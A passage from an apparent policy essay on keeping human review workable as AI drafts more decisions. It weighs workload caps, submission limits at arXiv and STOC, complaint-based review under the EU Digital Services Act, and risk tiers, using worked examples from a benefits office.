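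The evidence that the cap improved accuracy is mostly indirect, because the cap applied to the whole country and left no uncapped laboratories for comparison. Studies of workload do support some limit. When software selects the parts of a slide for a person to examine, a slide viewed only in those parts counts as half, which allows up to 200 a day. In a small 2010 study, Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues found that technologists using such a system became significantly less accurate above 100 slides a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended an average of no more than 70. Regulators had assumed that the software halved the work, but it apparently did not, and the same mistake would be easy to make with AI drafts.

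The partial rescreening misses most errors and is a poor measure of a technologist's accuracy. Suppose a technologist passes 10,000 slides a year as negative, and 20 of them are abnormal. A random tenth would contain about two of those 20. For a colleague who missed only ten, it would contain about one, so a supervisor could not reliably tell the two technologists apart within a year. Choosing slides from high-risk patients improves the odds of finding errors, but most missed cancers are still reported as negative.

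A workload cap replaces hasty review with a backlog, which can also do harm. If each check takes six minutes and each caseworker has six hours a day for review, the benefits office could set its cap at 60 drafts per caseworker. Its five caseworkers would then finish 300 of the 1,000 drafts that arrive each day. The backlog would grow by 700 a day, leaving 14,000 families waiting after four weeks. Unlike a laboratory, a benefits office cannot refuse work or send it elsewhere. But the backlog would at least show the legislature how many more caseworkers the office needs, whereas quickly signing all 1,000 drafts each day would hide the shortage.

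### Fewer papers per person

The remaining way to protect reviewers is to send them less to review, which Naito recommends for any system that accepts submissions from anyone. Scientific peer review shows why this is needed. By one estimate that Naito cites, AI wrote the full text of 21% of the reviews submitted to a large machine-learning conference in 2026. About one in twenty papers accepted at two leading conferences in 2025 contained at least two probably invented references.

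On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap, since monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 that September. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

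STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for 2027. It also publishes the submissions with their authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. In November 2026, the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

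Neither result proves that the caps failed, because the totals might have been even higher without them. One explanation that fits both results is that a personal cap limits only how many papers each person submits, while AI also lets more people write and submit papers. In Naito's equations, a binding limit on submissions stops V from growing, but only if it applies to the total. A cap of five also restricts very few people if hardly any theorist used to submit six papers. And if arXiv counts a paper only against the person who uploads it, five co-authors can take turns and submit ten a month.

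Naito's own design limits the total load. It weights each submission by features a computer can count, because a patent application with fifty claims and 120 pages takes far longer to examine than one with three claims and ten pages. It doesn't judge content, because human assessors would use up the review time the limit is meant to save, and an AI model might make things up. Submissions beyond the cap can still get in by another route, for instance after a waiting period tied to the submitter's identity. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed growth rates, the design postpones overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. This advantage disappears in most of the simulations if people learn to get around the limits within about six years.

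The main objection to volume limits is that they restrict access. Naito answers that a right to submit does not include a right to immediate processing. That is reasonable for a researcher with eleven papers, but less so for a small inventor whose rival files first, and it does not address the needs of a family without an income. A benefits office could limit how many drafts its software produces, but not how many people apply. The other 700 applicants would still need decisions, and a caseworker may need much longer than six minutes to write one from scratch.

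### Waiting for someone to complain

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further to save reviewers' time by letting software make the first decision, since social media companies remove too many posts for people to review every removal. Under Article 20, users can complain free of charge, and the company may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) notes that requiring a human at this stage implies that every earlier step may be automated, and doubts that a later review is enough to correct errors or prevent harm.

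Complaints direct reviewers to cases where they are likely to find mistakes, but few people complain. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the American insurance marketplace, denied in 2023, according to the health policy organisation KFF. The insurers changed their decision in 44% of those appeals. In Medicare Advantage, which is private insurance mainly for older Americans, patients appealed 11.7% of refused authorisations that year, and insurers changed their decision in 81.7% of those appeals. These rates do not show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong, since patients with strong cases probably appeal more often and may send in new evidence. Still, if only a tenth of the unappealed HealthCare.gov denials were wrong, those mistakes would outnumber the corrected denials by more than twenty to one.

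Four wrongful terminations a day in the benefits office add up to 20 a week. If one family in ten appeals, 18 of those terminations stand. Complaint-based review would miss almost all overpayments, because hardly anyone complains about receiving too much, even though the office may later demand the money back. It therefore suits deleted posts better than lost incomes, and it works better when the letter shows the income figure the office used.

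### Who ends up in which tier

Most of these arrangements leave some decisions without a human check, and people object to them for similar reasons. One is that decisions can be sorted wrongly. Sorting by type of decision is easy, but a €30 underpayment may also lose a family its free school meals if another agency relies on the same figure. A risk score can become less accurate as claims change, until the top tier contains too small a share of the errors for checking only that tier to work better than a brief check of every claim.

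An office can test for this by sampling the bottom tier. In the earlier example, the 700 drafts left unread each day contained six errors. Thirty random checks a day would find about five errors in four weeks. If they found 15 instead, the office would know that its ranking had got worse. The checks would take three hours a day, a tenth of the office's review time, and most of that would be spent on drafts with no errors.

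People also adjust their behaviour to thresholds. After a 2006 Czech law let officials award contracts below certain values with less competition, economists found a suspicious number of contracts priced just under the limits. Officials set those prices themselves, so gaming can come from inside the organisation. In the benefits office, a manager short of staff could record a termination as a "change of circumstances" to keep it out of the checked tier. Assigning some checks at random limits what people inside or outside the organisation can gain from gaming, and an auditor can look for an unusual number of cases just below a threshold.

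The hardest objection concerns fairness. Two families can suffer the same error, and only one gets a caseworker because the other's file looked ordinary. If the score was trained on errors that caseworkers found in the past, it will also tend to miss errors in groups whose files they seldom opened. Random sampling gives every file the same chance of review but catches fewer errors. Most people would probably accept less attention for a renewal than for a termination if the office published the rule, but they have more reason to object to a score that nobody can explain.

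Being placed in the checked tier can also be unfair. The Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose childcare benefit claims for closer examination, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data. In that system, a human check meant the applicant was under suspicion, as it does for passengers whom the passenger data software flags. Where a check would instead protect the applicant, the office could let anyone in the unread tier ask for one before the decision takes effect. If 5% of the 700 asked, the checks would take three and a half hours a day.
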